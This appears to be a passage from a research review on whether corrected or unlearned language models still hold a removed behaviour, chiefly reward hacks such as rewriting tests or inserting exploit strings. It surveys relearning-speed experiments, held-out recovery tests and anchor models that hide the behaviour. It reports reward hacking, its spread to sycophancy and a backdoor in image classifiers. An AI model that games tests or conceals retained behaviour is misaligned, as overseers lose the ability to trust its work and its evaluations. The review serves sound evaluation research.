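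Both groups of previously shocked rats froze more than both unshocked groups, so part of the effect was general. Rats previously shocked in cage A also froze more than those previously shocked in cage B, so part was specific to the cage. Time in cage A without shocks made no detectable difference. Comparing the rats shocked in cage A with the unshocked rats alone would have combined the two parts.

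Extinction can also slow learning in general. In *Savings in classical conditioning in the rabbit*, Weidemann and Kehoe (2003) trained rabbits briefly and then varied the amount of extinction. Rabbits given more extinction relearned the old signal more slowly, which looks like more thorough removal, but they also learned a new signal more slowly. While learning the new signal, they again responded strongly to the old one, even after extended extinction. If correction affects language models in a similar way, a developer who lengthened the correction could see slower relearning and wrongly conclude that less of the hack was left.

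### Learning to learn

Neural networks can also get faster at learning new tasks after they have learned earlier ones, an effect known as learning to learn. Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, trained an ordinary image network on ten tasks, adding one at a time. Each task was a yes-or-no question about a picture of coloured, textured objects, such as whether any of them was red. After adding each task, they trained the network until it reached 95% accuracy on that task and all the earlier ones. Half of the training examples came from the new task and half from the earlier ones.

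Once the network had mastered two tasks, each further task took less training than the one before. Davidson and Mozer added no special mechanism to produce this speed-up. When they mixed questions about colour, shape and texture in one sequence, the speed-up was about the same, so most of it seems to have come from the network getting better at processing these images in general.

A corrected model may relearn the hack quickly because its earlier training made it better at picking up any new habit in coding tasks, even if it retains no memory of the hack. It learned the hack and then learned to stop, which may amount to two extra tasks in the same setting. A control that had learned two other things in the same setting would have the same advantage.

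Earlier training does not always help, however. Davidson and Mozer's networks needed more training for the second task than for the first, although this interference nearly vanished when the two tasks were about different properties, such as colour and shape. Most relearning experiments involve only one or two earlier tasks, so prior training could make a control slower than a model without it. These networks also started from random weights, whereas a language model has seen an enormous variety of material before it learns any hack and may have little left to learn about how to learn.

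### Zhou's three histories

Zhou tested whether a model relearns a fact faster because it once learned that particular fact, or only because it had seen the fact's parts. The experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, and 576 invented facts. The facts were of six kinds, such as which element belongs to an imaginary entity, and each kind had eight possible answers. Zhou rejected any candidate fact whose answer the model already ranked first. Zhou used two-thirds of the facts to settle the procedure and the other 192 to produce the main results.

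Each fact could have one of three histories. For the fact that Myrorak's element is zoridium, they were:

| History | What the model read about Myrorak's element | What else it read |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | It is zoridium | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |
| Control | Nothing | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha; Dalooq's element is zoridium |
| Wrong | It is queltrium | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |

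The model read each history as ten statements in varied wording. The word zoridium appears as often under Control as under Learned, but never with the name Myrorak. Zhou describes the two histories as also matched on exposure to the name, but in this example Myrorak appears in all ten statements under Learned and only five under Control. Under Wrong, the name appears in all ten, and the model was trained to give a false answer of the right kind to the question about Myrorak's element.

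Some facts are easier to learn than others, so Zhou counterbalanced the histories. Each run assigned a third of the facts to each history, and the assignments rotated over three runs, so every fact was Learned in one model, Control in another and Wrong in a third. An easy fact therefore helped all three histories equally. The design also controls for differences between whole models, because every model contained facts with all three histories. A similar design might work for reward hacks. One model would learn hack A and another hack B, and both would be corrected and then tested on both hacks.

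Next, Zhou trained every model on about 3,000 other invented facts without repeating the original ones, which made the models partly forget the originals. This forgetting is a weaker analogy for correction than extinction is, because the new material contained no signal to stop giving the old answers. Zhou then retrained each fact separately from the saved weights, using two statements such as "Relearn: the element of Myrorak is zoridium", and tested it with differently worded questions.

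The measure starts from the probability p that the model gives to the true answer among the eight possible ones, and converts it to log-odds:

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

The unit is the nat. An increase of 1 nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For each history Zhou computed the gain in L since the start of relearning, averaged over the early updates, and then took the difference between two histories:

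S = (average gain under Learned) − (average gain under Control)

S is a difference-in-differences measure. The first subtraction removes each history's starting level, and the second removes the learning that both histories share. In an invented example, L rises from −0.5 to 1.5 under Learned and from −0.9 to 0.9 under Control, so the gains are 2.0 and 1.8 and S is 0.2.

In the main experiment, which used only Learned and Control, S averaged 0.177 nats. It was positive for all three random seeds (0.160, 0.209 and 0.162), and each confidence interval excluded zero. The effect is consistent but small, since an increase of 0.177 nats raises the odds by about 19%, enough to take a probability from 50% to 54%. The Learned facts were still at a higher level when relearning began, but the advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this.

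A second experiment with all three histories tested whether practice with the question could explain the result. If it could, facts under Wrong should also have done better than those under Control, but they did not.

| Comparison | Mean advantage in nats | Lowest and highest seed | Updates saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned over Control, first experiment | 0.177 | 0.160 to 0.209 | 18% |
| Learned over Control, second experiment | 0.170 | 0.081 to 0.239 | 19% |
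| Wrong over Control | −0.002 | −0.036 to 0.022 | −5% |
| Learned over Wrong | 0.171 | 0.117 to 0.217 | 24% |

The last column needs care because it mixes two references. Zhou divided the number of updates that Learned saved over Control, about 0.69, by the number needed to teach a fact the model had never seen, between 3.7 and 4.0. The numerator therefore uses a related-exposure control as its reference, while the denominator uses untrained material. Having once learned a particular fact seems to save about 18% of the updates needed to teach a new fact. Zhou had to estimate this saving of less than one update by interpolating between measurements at 2 and 4 updates. For one of the three seeds, the confidence interval for the share saved included zero. The result in nats is more reliable.

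### Why Wrong is an imperfect control

The average of −0.002 for Wrong over Control does not show that practice with the question has no effect, because the Wrong history could have two opposing effects that cancel. It makes the model familiar with the question, which could speed up relearning, but it also teaches a rival answer that the model then has to unlearn, which could slow relearning.

Suppose that effects on the gain simply add. Let B be the benefit of having learned the true answer, F the benefit of familiarity with the question, and I the cost of a rival answer. Then

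Learned − Control = B + F

Wrong − Control = F − I

Learned − Wrong = B + I

Zhou measured the first two as 0.170 and −0.002, and the third follows from them, so there are two independent measurements for three unknowns. If I is zero, so is F, and B is the full 0.170. If I is 0.05, F is also about 0.05, and B is about 0.12. There are signs that I is above zero. After adjusting for starting behaviour, facts under Wrong did slightly worse than those under Control for every seed, by 0.026 to 0.054 nats. Zhou therefore treats Learned over Wrong as an upper bound on B and doesn't claim that Wrong and Control relearn equally fast.

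A better control would make the question familiar without teaching any one answer, for example by giving a different answer each time. Zhou leaves this to future work.

Avoiding a competing behaviour in the control may be even harder when the behaviour being tested is a reward hack. A model can read about Myrorak without learning anything about its element, but it can't work on a programming task without attempting some solution. Rewarding honest solutions strengthens a habit that competes with the hack. A control trained heavily this way could learn the hack slowly because it has to unlearn honest solutions first, which would make the corrected model seem to have kept more of the hack than it had. The correction probably gives the corrected model a similar habit, so the problem is smaller when both models have gone through the same correction.

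### A forgotten language

*Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used whole languages, which take more learning than isolated facts, and made the forgetting nearly complete. Its models were speech recognisers, which turn recordings into text, with 109 million parameters. They simulated people adopted abroad as small children, who lose their first language but can later relearn its sounds faster than other people learn them.

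Plantinga and colleagues trained one group of models on German for 8,400 updates and then switched abruptly to French. Within 4,000 updates, the models had lost their German, according to a test that combined the part of the model that processes sound with the original German part that produces text. This combination predicted the next piece of a German sentence correctly 25.9% of the time, and 25.4% of the time when given shuffled input, so it was guessing from the text alone. By the end of training, the models that had started on German were about as accurate in French (93.6%) as models trained only on French (93.7%).

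Then all the models learned German. The reference models had trained only on French, and the related-exposure controls had started with English before switching to French. Models that had started with German reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only models and 12.8% fewer than the models that had started with English.

These two numbers together show how much of the advantage came from having learned just any earlier language. If a French-only model needs 1,000 steps, a model that started with German needs 857. Since 857 is 12.8% below the figure for the English-first models, those need about 983. As ratios,

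857/1,000 = (983/1,000) × (857/983)

0.857 = 0.983 × 0.872

Starting with English saved about 17 steps, compared with 143 for starting with German. General transfer can therefore account for roughly an eighth of the savings. It may account for none, because the confidence intervals around 14.3% and 12.8% each extend about two percentage points in either direction.

Transfer was much larger earlier in training. After the switch, models that had started with German reached 80% accuracy in French in 30% fewer steps than models that learned French from scratch. Only the models that had started with German had already learned to process speech. By the time the models learned German at the end, all of them had trained extensively on French, and an extra language added little. This is some reason to hope that general practice will matter less between two copies of a large, well-trained model, although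 a specific test-file format could still be new to one of them.

Besides relearning speed, Plantinga and colleagues found an apparent trace of German in how the models organised German recordings internally. They measured how far the models' similarity to German-only models exceeded the level expected of a French-only model, as a share of the possible range. Models that had started with German scored 8.3% and those that had started with English scored 6.3%, with overlapping uncertainties. Most of the apparent trace of German on this measure could therefore be something that English also leaves behind, and only the relearning test clearly separated the two groups.

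Plantinga and colleagues exchanged layers between German-first and French-only models to find out where in the network the advantage came from. The part that processes sound has twelve layers. The first four handle simpler features of the audio, and the middle ones carry the most information about phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. After each exchange, they trained the models on French for 2,000 steps, adjusting only small parts at the edges of the transplanted section so that it would work with the layers around it. Then they repeated the German test.

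Plantinga and colleagues compared only pairs of models that had both had layers transplanted, because the operation itself could damage a model and slow its learning. The gap between German-first and French-only models shrank most when they exchanged the earliest layers. They write in the abstract that the advantage disappeared, but in the introduction they mention only a significant fraction, so it is safer to conclude that the exchange removed much of it. The result still links faster relearning to particular weights and not just to the model's overall history. However, the exchange was with French-only models, so the early layers may have carried both the memory of German and the small general benefit of an earlier language.

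### When the control is too close

A control trained on related harmless material may learn part of the behaviour itself. It will then learn the rest quickly for the same reason as the corrected model, and the comparison will hide real savings. For example, a control trained to edit test files on request already has most of the skills needed to cheat by rewriting tests, and may lack only the tendency to do so.

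*Bilingual Episodic Memory* (MacLeod, 1976) summarises memory experiments by Nelson and others in which people learned the pair 56–CAR, forgot it, and then either relearned CAR or learned a new word for the same number. CAR was the easiest to learn, but BUICK and VEHICLE were also easier than an unrelated word. An experimenter who used BUICK as the control would therefore have subtracted part of the memory of CAR. It is also hard to judge by intuition how close two words are. AUTO, which means almost the same as CAR, was not reliably easier to learn than an unrelated word, and neither were words that people only associate with cars.

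MacLeod's own experiment is an even clearer case. Students of French learned a mixed list of English and French words, and five weeks later relearned words in one language. They showed savings when a forgotten word's meaning stayed the same, but whether its language also stayed the same made no significant difference. Someone who compared relearning HORSE with learning CHEVAL in its place would therefore have found little or no savings. They might have concluded that nothing remained of the original, even though its meaning had survived and helped with both words.

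The same problem may arise with Macrae and Kehoe's rabbits. While the second group was learning its new signal, it also began responding again to the old one, which no longer predicted anything. Whatever made the new signal quick to learn may have been part of what the rabbits had kept from learning the old one. If so, subtracting their speed from the first group's would remove some of the memory the test is meant to detect. The recovery also suggests that giving a corrected model related practice before the test could bring the hack back, so any such practice belongs in a separate copy.

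One precaution is to check the control before relearning. Zhou let the experiment continue only if facts under Control still had log-odds of −0.5 or lower for the true answer, a probability of at most 38% among eight options. This check catches a control that has visibly learned the behaviour, but it would miss one that has partly learned the behaviour without showing it.

Adding a never-trained reference helps more, because the related-exposure control can reduce the measured savings by no more than its own gain over that reference. In the speech experiment, the English-first models gained 17 steps out of 1,000. Even if all 17 came from sounds that English and German share, and were counted as memory of German, the savings would rise only from 126 steps to 143. Over-matching therefore hardly matters there, despite the close relation between the two languages. It matters much more in the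 earlier invented example, where the corrected model needed 80 steps, the related-exposure control 82 and the never-trained reference 90. The control's 8-step gain could reflect ordinary familiarity with test files or a piece of the hack that it learned in practice. Between 2 and 10 steps may therefore be due to the hack, and the three relearning times can't narrow that range. Further controls could narrow it if each shared a little less with the hack than the one before, much as Nelson's experiments moved from the original word to related and unrelated ones.

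## Testing recovery of held-out examples instead of speed

Every comparison so far trains the models on the behaviour being tested, so with enough training all of them will show it, and only their speed can differ. Deeb and Roger think the argument should not rest on speed. Besides the missing baseline and the methods that slow fine-tuning, they object that training on the target behaviour teaches it again. Once a model has seen an answer during the test, giving that answer no longer shows that the model had retained it from before.

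Their alternative is to retrain the model on material that can't reveal the answers under test. The tester can then train for as long as they like, at whatever learning rate works best, and any answer that comes back must already have been in the weights.

### Retraining on T and measuring V

The test has five steps:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that are independent, so that knowing all but one of them doesn't help anyone guess the last. For example, Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, and Pac-Man came out in 1980.
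2. Split the facts at random into two sets, T and V.
3. Unlearn both sets.
4. Retrain the model on T only.
5. Measure its accuracy on V.

If the unlearning only taught the model to withhold facts of this kind, training it to answer T should undo the withholding in general, so it should also answer V correctly again. If the unlearning removed the facts, the model will relearn T but should still be guessing on V.

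This connects to the definition of removal as zero mutual information, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, under which the weights after unlearning reveal nothing about the answer Y. Nobody can calculate this for billions of weights, but accuracy on V gives indirect evidence. Write A(U(θ), T) for the model after retraining. If T adds no information about Y to what the weights already hold, then

I(A(U(θ), T); Y) ≤ I(U(θ); Y)

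because training can't create information that neither the weights nor the data contain. High accuracy on V therefore means that the information had survived unlearning. Accuracy at chance is weaker evidence, since a different kind of retraining might have brought the answers out. For this reason Deeb and Roger judge an unlearning method by the most successful attack anyone can find, and treat retraining on T as one candidate.

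### The 2024 results

Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, using four sets of multiple-choice questions. Three covered facts the model had learned in pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and questions about biological and cyber weapons. The fourth covered the birth years of invented people, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. Each run used 628 facts for T and 157 for V. They used plain sentences stating the facts for unlearning, and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing.

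They tried three unlearning methods. One raises the model's error on the unwanted facts while training it on other text, one (RMU) disrupts its internal activity on the unwanted topics, and one trains it on wrong answers. In the main results they considered only unlearning that cost the model at most 5% of its accuracy on material it was meant to keep. Their measure was

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining)

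For the pretrained facts, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. They also retrained a model that its developers had treated with RepNoise, a method designed to make models resist fine-tuning. After a wide search over learning rates and training lengths, the treated model did as well as the original model after fine-tuning. In a test that counted steps, the treated model might have appeared well corrected.

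For the birthdays, by contrast, recovery was high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. A model guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so a rate that low suggests that little knowledge survived. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and is easy to reverse, so they recommend testing unlearning on facts learned in pretraining. But a reward hack that appears late in training may resemble the birthdays more than it resembles pretrained facts.

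They also checked that the test can find birthdays that remain hidden in a model. They taught the birthdays to the first half of the model's layers, then froze those layers and applied unlearning to only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining on T brought it back to 83%.

### Later results with the same test

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) also tested relearning from related material. It used text about other Harry Potter characters to try to recover the name Hermione Granger, which the text never mentioned. Researchers have since used Deeb and Roger's test to develop unlearning methods that resist relearning much better.

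Sondej and Yang (2025) observe in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* that unlearning one fact damages others. In a small Llama model, the update that unlearned Paris as the capital of France affected Madrid as the capital of Spain 84% as strongly. An update can make "Paris" less likely by damaging the model's idea of a capital, and retraining on other capitals repairs that damage. Their method, CIR, removes from each update whatever is common to many texts, so that the update targets only what is specific to the fact. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) add a similar filter, MCU, to the unlearning objective in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B, as percentage accuracy before and after retraining on T. MLP Breaking is an unlearning method that disrupts the layers thought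 to store facts.

| Method | Years | Cyber weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 68.4 | 57.6 | 64.0 |
| RMU | 33.0 → 64.3 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.0 → 51.5 | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 32.7 → 39.4 | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 → 30.9 | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 |

The finding that older methods leave most of the knowledge recoverable has held up, but it isn't true of unlearning in general.

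Under the mutual-information definition, the older methods still fail to remove the information, even if Sondej and Yang are right that the answers return through the repair of damaged concepts and not because the model stops withholding them. If repairing the concept of a capital brings back Madrid, the link between Spain and Madrid must have stayed in the weights. The definition counts that link regardless of what had made it unusable.

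The low numbers in the last row are harder to interpret. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, show that a model can do well on this test while still holding the information. To try to make the model block separate groups of facts separately, they split the facts into groups A, B and C. They first unlearned A while training the model to keep B and C, then unlearned A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearned all three. With RMU as the underlying method, retraining on multiple-choice questions from C left accuracy on A at 26%, compared with 43% after ordinary RMU. But retraining on plain text about C raised accuracy on A to 36%, so some of A had probably survived. Deeb and Roger had warned that their test could miss facts hidden in separate parts of a model.

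### The never-trained control inside the test

Guessing gives 25% accuracy on this test, but that figure can replace a comparison model as the floor only if training on T would not raise accuracy on V in a model that had learned neither. Deeb and Roger state this condition themselves. It is a prediction about a never-trained reference model, so using 25% still means assuming that the baseline equals chance.

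They tested the assumption on the birthdays by retraining a model that had never seen any of them. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, which they take as confirmation. The 6 points above chance could come from a small leak from T to V, or from reporting the best result among several learning rates and training lengths.

A few duplicated names in the data can change the result. An early version of the birthday set accidentally included some names twice, with different birthdays, and retraining on T recovered the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three unlearning methods.

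They could not run the same check on the pretrained facts, because it would need a Llama model that had never read them. The 88% figure therefore comes from the three datasets for which nobody has measured the floor. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) show that accuracy on held-out questions can rise even when the model has nothing to recover. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions from TOFU, a standard unlearning dataset about 200 invented authors. Its accuracy on other TOFU questions rose significantly. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it could not have been remembering the answers, and the questions must share patterns that help with one another.

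Some of these patterns may have more to do with how to answer multiple-choice questions than with the subject. Sondej and Yang looked at 28 of their cyber-weapon questions. The right answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions on which retraining had raised accuracy, but in only 1 of the other 7. A model that learns from T to pick the longest option will do better on V without knowing any of the facts V tests. Feng and colleagues also found that measured recovery depends on how answers are scored. Unlearned models regained their original accuracy when scored on the letter of the right option, but often not when scored on the probability of its text.

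Such leakage probably doesn't explain the 88%, because it would have to raise a model that never knew the dates almost to the accuracy of one that did. The newer methods provide a rough check. After retraining on T, the best of Xiao and colleagues' unlearned models scored 31 to 34% on the dates. Evidently, studying some dates doesn't teach a model the rest, unless the unlearning had also made those models bad at learning dates.

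When recovery is low, however, the interpretation depends heavily on the floor. One of Xiao and colleagues' models, which combined RMU with both filters, scored 33.7% on the dates after retraining, compared with 68.4% for the original model. Dividing the first score by the second gives 49% recovery. Subtracting a floor of 25% from both scores gives 8.7/43.4, or 20%. A floor of 31.2%, borrowed from the birthdays for illustration, gives 2.5/37.2, or 7%. Finding the right floor requires a never-trained reference model that gets the same retraining, and a later measure, relearning gain, includes one for this reason.

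### Splitting a reward hack into parts

To apply the test to reward hacking, a developer could divide a model's exploits into T and V, correct all of them, retrain on T and see whether those in V return. This works without a comparison model only if learning some exploits doesn't teach a model others, but the evidence indicates that it does.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an experiment close to the one needed here. EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, fine-tuned models on 13 of those kinds and tested them on the other 13. It started from publicly released models rather than corrected hackers, so the results estimate what a never-trained reference would do. When not asked to hack, GPT-OSS 20B used the unseen exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in under 5%. If a corrected model used them in 40% of cases after the same retraining,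 its rate would be about 15 points above the baseline for GPT-OSS and more than 35 points above it for Qwen.

Other experiments found transfer over greater distances:

- *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, which describes itself as the first study of the question, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on four datasets that rewarded hacking. The model then hacked 2.6 times as often on four others, although the increase ranged from 1 to 19 percentage points.
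- Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of hackable coding tasks, and both also hacked in environments with a different structure.
- *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that hacking spread from its own test environment to two sets of programming problems, and was less common on the harder set.
- Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a model to cheat on code tests, and its rate of sycophancy (giving up correct answers when a user disagrees) rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training for sycophancy raised cheating on code from 4.2% to 28.3%.

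So even a split between cheating on code and flattering users would fail the independence condition. Deeb and Roger similarly say that their test doesn't cover capabilities such as coding, which are hard to divide into parts that share little information.

Knowing an exploit is different from being inclined to use it. When EleutherAI explicitly asked for hacks, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35% of the unseen exploits, so they differed mainly in how often they hacked without being asked. Knowledge of some exploits can be split into separate parts. One of EleutherAI's simplest exploits is to insert a particular string as a comment. A developer could invent many such strings, one for each family of tasks, teach a model all of them and then correct it. Retraining the model on half the strings should make it willing to cheat again. If the tasks contain no hints, no model could guess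 the other half, so producing them would show that the knowledge had survived the correction.

The inclination to cheat can't be split in the same way, because retraining on any exploit rewards cheating itself. It may also be harder to remove. Sondej and Yang warn that CIR works by ignoring whatever is common to many texts, so it suits isolated facts but not tendencies such as deceptiveness. To find out whether the inclination survived correction, a developer still has to compare the corrected model with one that never learned to hack. The comparison can measure how fast each model starts cheating or how often it uses exploits it has not practised.

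## Checking the test on models known to hide or lack the behaviour

Comparing a corrected model with a reference is informative only if the relearning test works. A developer can check this by first running the test on models built to show the behaviour, hide it, or lack it. If the test can't distinguish the models that hide the behaviour from those that lack it, its result for an unknown model is uninformative, even if the reasoning behind the test is sensible.

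The models that hide the behaviour matter most, but an earlier check of this kind left them out. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, trained 30 language models on a set of invented facts and another 30 without them, then tested how well each of 12 unlearning measures separated the two groups. Neither group included models that, like a corrected model, had learned the facts but no longer showed them. A measure could therefore separate the two groups well and still fail to tell suppression from removal.

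No measure that uses only a model's outputs can determine in general whether the model has lost information or still contains it. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) prove this by construction in *Forgetting by Rewriting*. They start with any model that has forgotten something, add to its hidden layer all the features that the original model computed, and connect those features to the output with weights of zero. The model now contains the old information, but its outputs are the same as before for every input.

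They also describe a case where relearning does reveal the difference. They gave image classifiers a backdoor, then edited a single layer, which cut the backdoor's success rate to between 1.5 and 7.8%, depending on the trigger. When they had edited the last layer, a single training step on 120 clean and 8 triggered images raised the rate to between 76 and 100%. A classifier that never had the backdoor stayed at 1 to 2% after the same step.

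### Three kinds of known model

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built all three kinds of model to study unlearning in language models. The facts were the birth cities of 156 invented people, drawn from 12 real cities such as Oslo and Cairo. Kaleem taught 108 of these facts to two small models, GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Qwen3-0.6B (596 million), and chose 48 of the 108 for unlearning. Neither model was taught about the other 48 of the 156 people, who served as controls.

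Kaleem calls the models of known status anchors:

- The present anchor learned all 108 cities and went through no unlearning. It gives the right city for all 48 people in the forget group.
- The absent anchor is a never-trained reference. It started from the same base model and trained for the same number of epochs, but only on the other 60 people. It gets 2 to 6% of the 48 cities right, no better than guessing.
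- The suppressed anchors started as copies of the present anchor. Kaleem trained them to stop giving the 48 cities, but let only the upper layers change. In GPT-2 these were the top one or three of 12 layers, and in Qwen3 the top one or seven of 28.

Freezing the lower layers guarantees that they keep whatever information they held. Each layer of a language model works on the output of the layer below, so the output of the frozen layers depends only on the text and their own weights, which unlearning doesn't change. For any question, the suppressed anchor's internal state at the top of the frozen layers is therefore identical to the present anchor's. If that state encoded the city before unlearning, it still does afterwards, even if the model never names the city.

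### Relearning gain and AUROC

Kaleem's relearning measure follows Deeb and Roger's test: it retrains a model on half of the 48 people and measures how much its accuracy rises on the other half. To allow for a general improvement at this kind of question, Kaleem compares the rise with that in a control arm, which trains on people the model had never learned about:

relearning gain = (rise after training on forgotten people) − (rise in the control arm)

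Kaleem discusses this as a measure of relearning speed, although it isn't a count of steps. Running the same procedure on the model known to lack the behaviour provides the floor that Deeb and Roger could not measure for pretrained facts.

Kaleem compares a model with the absent anchor by scoring each of the 48 people in both models and calculating the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen person scores higher in the first model than a randomly chosen person does in the second, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means the scores don't separate the models, 1 means every score in the first model is higher than every score in the second, and 0 means every score is lower.

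Suppose three people score 0, 1 and 1 in the model under test, and 0, 0 and 1 in the absent anchor. Of the nine possible pairings, the score from the model under test is higher in four, equal in four and lower in one. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (4 + 2)/9, or 0.67. With 48 people in each model and no real difference between them, the standard error is up to about 0.06. An AUROC of 0.55 could therefore easily be due to chance.

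### Results on the known models

Measuring behaviour hardly separated the suppressed anchors, which hide the behaviour, from the absent anchor, which lacks it. The AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58 on both networks, both with the questions used in training and with new wordings. Relearning gain did separate the anchors, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.80.

Two methods of looking inside the models more clearly separated those that hide the behaviour from those that lack it. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity, scored 0.81 to 0.89 on the last layer. The logit lens applies the model's own output stage to a middle layer's activity to show which answer the model would give from there. It scored 0.88 to 1.00.

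The probes also provide evidence that the lower layers contained the cities in the first place. Freezing those layers ensures only that retraining removed nothing from them, and an upper layer could have looked up the city from the name. Kaleem trained each probe on some people and tested it on others, so it could not succeed by memorising which name goes with which city. In the GPT-2 anchor with only its top layer retrained, a probe three-quarters of the way up, well inside the frozen part, scored 0.91.

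Testing on the known models also revealed a bad measure. An earlier, unpublished version of the study counted a change as specific to the forgotten facts if the model's internal activity had moved at least 1.5 times as far on those facts as on the control people. LEACE failed this test on GPT-2 even though it provably removes all linear information about the city, while a suppressed anchor passed on Qwen3 with 27 of its 28 layers unchanged.

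### When probes and relearning disagree

Kaleem then applied the same measures to two ordinary unlearning methods, negative preference optimisation (NPO) and RMU. NPO treats the answers to be forgotten as ones to avoid. Kaleem had also used it to make the suppressed anchors, but here it could change every layer. Deeb and Roger had also tested RMU. Judged by probe accuracy, both methods removed the facts nearly or completely from Qwen3. Accuracy fell to 10% with RMU and to between 11% and 17% in the three NPO runs, compared with about 10% for the absent anchor.

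To compare different measures, Kaleem places each model on a scale between the absent and present anchors:

position = (model's average − absent anchor's average) / (present anchor's average − absent anchor's average)

Positions are measured on a scale where the absent anchor is at 0 and the present anchor is at 1. Suppose the average relearning gain is 2 percentage points for the absent anchor and 12 for the present anchor. A model that gains 9 points then has a position of (9 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 0.7, and one that gains 34 points is at (34 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 3.2. These gains are invented, but the positions are close to those Kaleem found. The table gives results for Qwen3, except that the anchors' AUROC for relearning gain also covers GPT-2. The probe positions are for a layer three-quarters of the way up the model.

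| Measure | Suppressed anchors | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, position | 0.78 to 1.00 | 0.01 to 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Relearning gain, position | 1.3 to 3.2 | 0.70 to 0.84 | 3.2 |
| Relearning gain, AUROC | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Logit lens in the middle layers, AUROC | 0.88 to 0.99 | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.76 |

For RMU, probing and retraining gave clearly different results. The probes found no more information about the cities than in a model that had never learned them, but retraining on half of the people raised accuracy on the rest at least as much as it did in models known to hold the facts.

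The evidence for NPO is weaker than its positions suggest. Kaleem concludes that NPO models relearn much faster than a never-taught one, but their AUROC of 0.58 to 0.61 is barely above the 0.58 that counted as no separation for behaviour. All three NPO runs showed faster relearning, but Kaleem compared them with a single absent anchor, so if that model gained unusually little, all three results would be too high. The two NPO runs on GPT-2 scored 0.61 and 0.69, which supports the finding a little.

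A probe can miss information that is still in a model because it can only read information stored in a simple form. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) uses a more powerful method, training a small text generator instead of a classifier on each layer's activity. It reports that current unlearning methods mostly leave the sensitive content in that activity.

The logit lens has a similar weakness. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) compared it with a method that copies the unlearned model's internal activations into the original model and checks whether the original can still produce the answer. For one fact, the logit lens gave a score of 0.80 and the copying method gave 0.21, on a scale from 0 (intact) to 1 (erased). Unlearning had apparently changed the form of the information so that the output stage could no longer read it directly, but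 the original model's remaining layers could.

Kaleem suggests that relearning may also depend on how close the weights still are to those of the model that had learned the facts, and that no measure of internal activity captures this closeness.

### Positions above 1

A position above 1 means that a model's relearning gain is larger than that of the present anchor, which knows every fact. It can't mean that the model knows more, because the suppressed anchors have positions of 1.3 to 3.2 even though they started as copies of the present anchor and learned nothing more about the forgotten people.

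The likely reason is that the present anchor already gets every answer right, so it can show a positive gain only if its accuracy falls in the control arm, where training on unfamiliar people may disturb the old answers. The suppressed anchors start near chance, so they have much more room to improve. Kaleem warns that the position is unstable when the present and absent anchors barely differ. If the present anchor in the example above gained 7 points instead of 12, the model at 0.7 would move to 1.4 without changing.

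The suppressed anchors also start from a low accuracy, so comparing the unlearned models with them avoids this problem. Dividing an unlearned model's position by a suppressed anchor's position cancels the unstable denominator. For NPO on Qwen3, the result is between 0.70/3.2 and 0.84/1.3, or 22 to 65% of the suppressed anchors' gain above the never-taught level. For RMU, it is between 100 and 246%.

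Even these percentages don't measure how much knowledge is left. RMU's percentage is about four times NPO's, but that may only be because retraining undoes RMU's changes more easily. Retraining on some facts can recover the rest at once if a single obstacle blocks them all, but it will recover less if the obstacle differs from fact to fact, even though the model may still store just as much. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly argues that resistance to relearning depends on which weights unlearning changes, as well as how much it changes them.

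A score can be read as an amount only if the test has been checked on known cases between the two extremes. Lee, Kim and Jo checked their copying method on one-billion-parameter models that had never seen 10% or 50% of the forgotten material, and the scores were roughly proportional, at 0.15 and 0.50. Kaleem's study has no reference models that learned only some of the facts, so it is unknown whether half the knowledge would produce half the relearning gain.

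### Answers pushed below the never-taught level

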